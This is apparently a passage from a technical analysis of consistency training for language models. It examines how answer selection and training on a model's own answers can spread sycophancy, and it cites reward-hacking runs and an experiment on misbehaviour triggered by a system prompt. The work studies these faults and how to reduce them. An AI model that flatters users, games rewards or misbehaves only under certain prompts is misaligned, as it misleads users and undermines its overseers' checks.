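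Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are sycophantic. A random answer is sycophantic 50% of the time. With three answers to choose from, at least one has a high score 87.5% of the time, so the selected answer is sycophantic with probability

$$0.875\times0.6+0.125\times0.4=0.575.$$

With more answers, this approaches 60%. If sycophancy were equally common at both scores, selection would change nothing.

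A developer can estimate $\eta$ before training by sorting sampled answers by score and checking how many in each group show the fault. In most of Africa and Mani's models, the share of answers showing the fault varied by less than 10 points between groups, so selection should have had little effect. In one series of reward-hacking runs, using a single answer worked about as well as, or better than, choosing among up to 16. The proposition is a useful check but doesn't explain most of the results. It also can't explain the largest increases in sycophancy among the answer-writing methods. Those came from revising answers and attaching scores, and neither method selects among candidates.

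### Why the sycophancy results disagree

Irpan's models became less sycophantic with BCT and ACT, while Africa and Mani's became more so. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before consistency training. Irpan's models usually behaved well on clean prompts, so training spread that behaviour. Africa and Mani's models already confirmed wrong answers about 78% of the time, and their own answers often contained the same fault.

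This explanation fits the methods that train on the model's replies to users who have proposed an answer. It fits BCT and ACT less well, because the clean prompt in the paper's example asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no opinion to agree with. The paper's appendix also describes a different BCT loss, which matches token probabilities near the ends of the two prompts. In the example, those endings have different words, and this mismatch could cause part of the rise in sycophancy under BCT and ACT.

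An experiment by Gautam and colleagues supports the general principle better. They fine-tuned three models on harmful data, always with a system prompt describing the bad trait. The models misbehaved in 29% to 40% of replies when that prompt was present and almost never when it was absent. BCT on fewer than 200 of each model's own clean answers reduced misbehaviour with the prompt to close to zero, while the same amount of ordinary instruction tuning removed only part of it. These models had also been trained to misbehave, but their clean answers were good, and BCT taught them to behave similarly when the prompt was present.

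### Paraphrase training on a model's own answers

Paraphrase training without correct answers has the same weakness, and it has no clean prompt to rely on. Training on majority answers can spread a behavioural fault as well as a factual error, and measures of paraphrase consistency may not reveal it. If all five wordings include the user's opinion that the answer is A, a model that always agrees with the user gets a perfect consistency score.

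Agreement between answers is not a safe filter for targets either. Africa and Mani's closest test of this kept an answer only if it matched the model's answer in at least one other format, and sycophancy rose by 4.2 points. Irpan and colleagues instead filtered by behaviour, keeping only prompts for which the clean answer was known to be safe. The equivalent for paraphrases is to keep a pseudo-label only if something other than agreement supports it, such as a program's test cases. A developer should also test for sycophancy and other known faults before and after training, on the model size that will be deployed.
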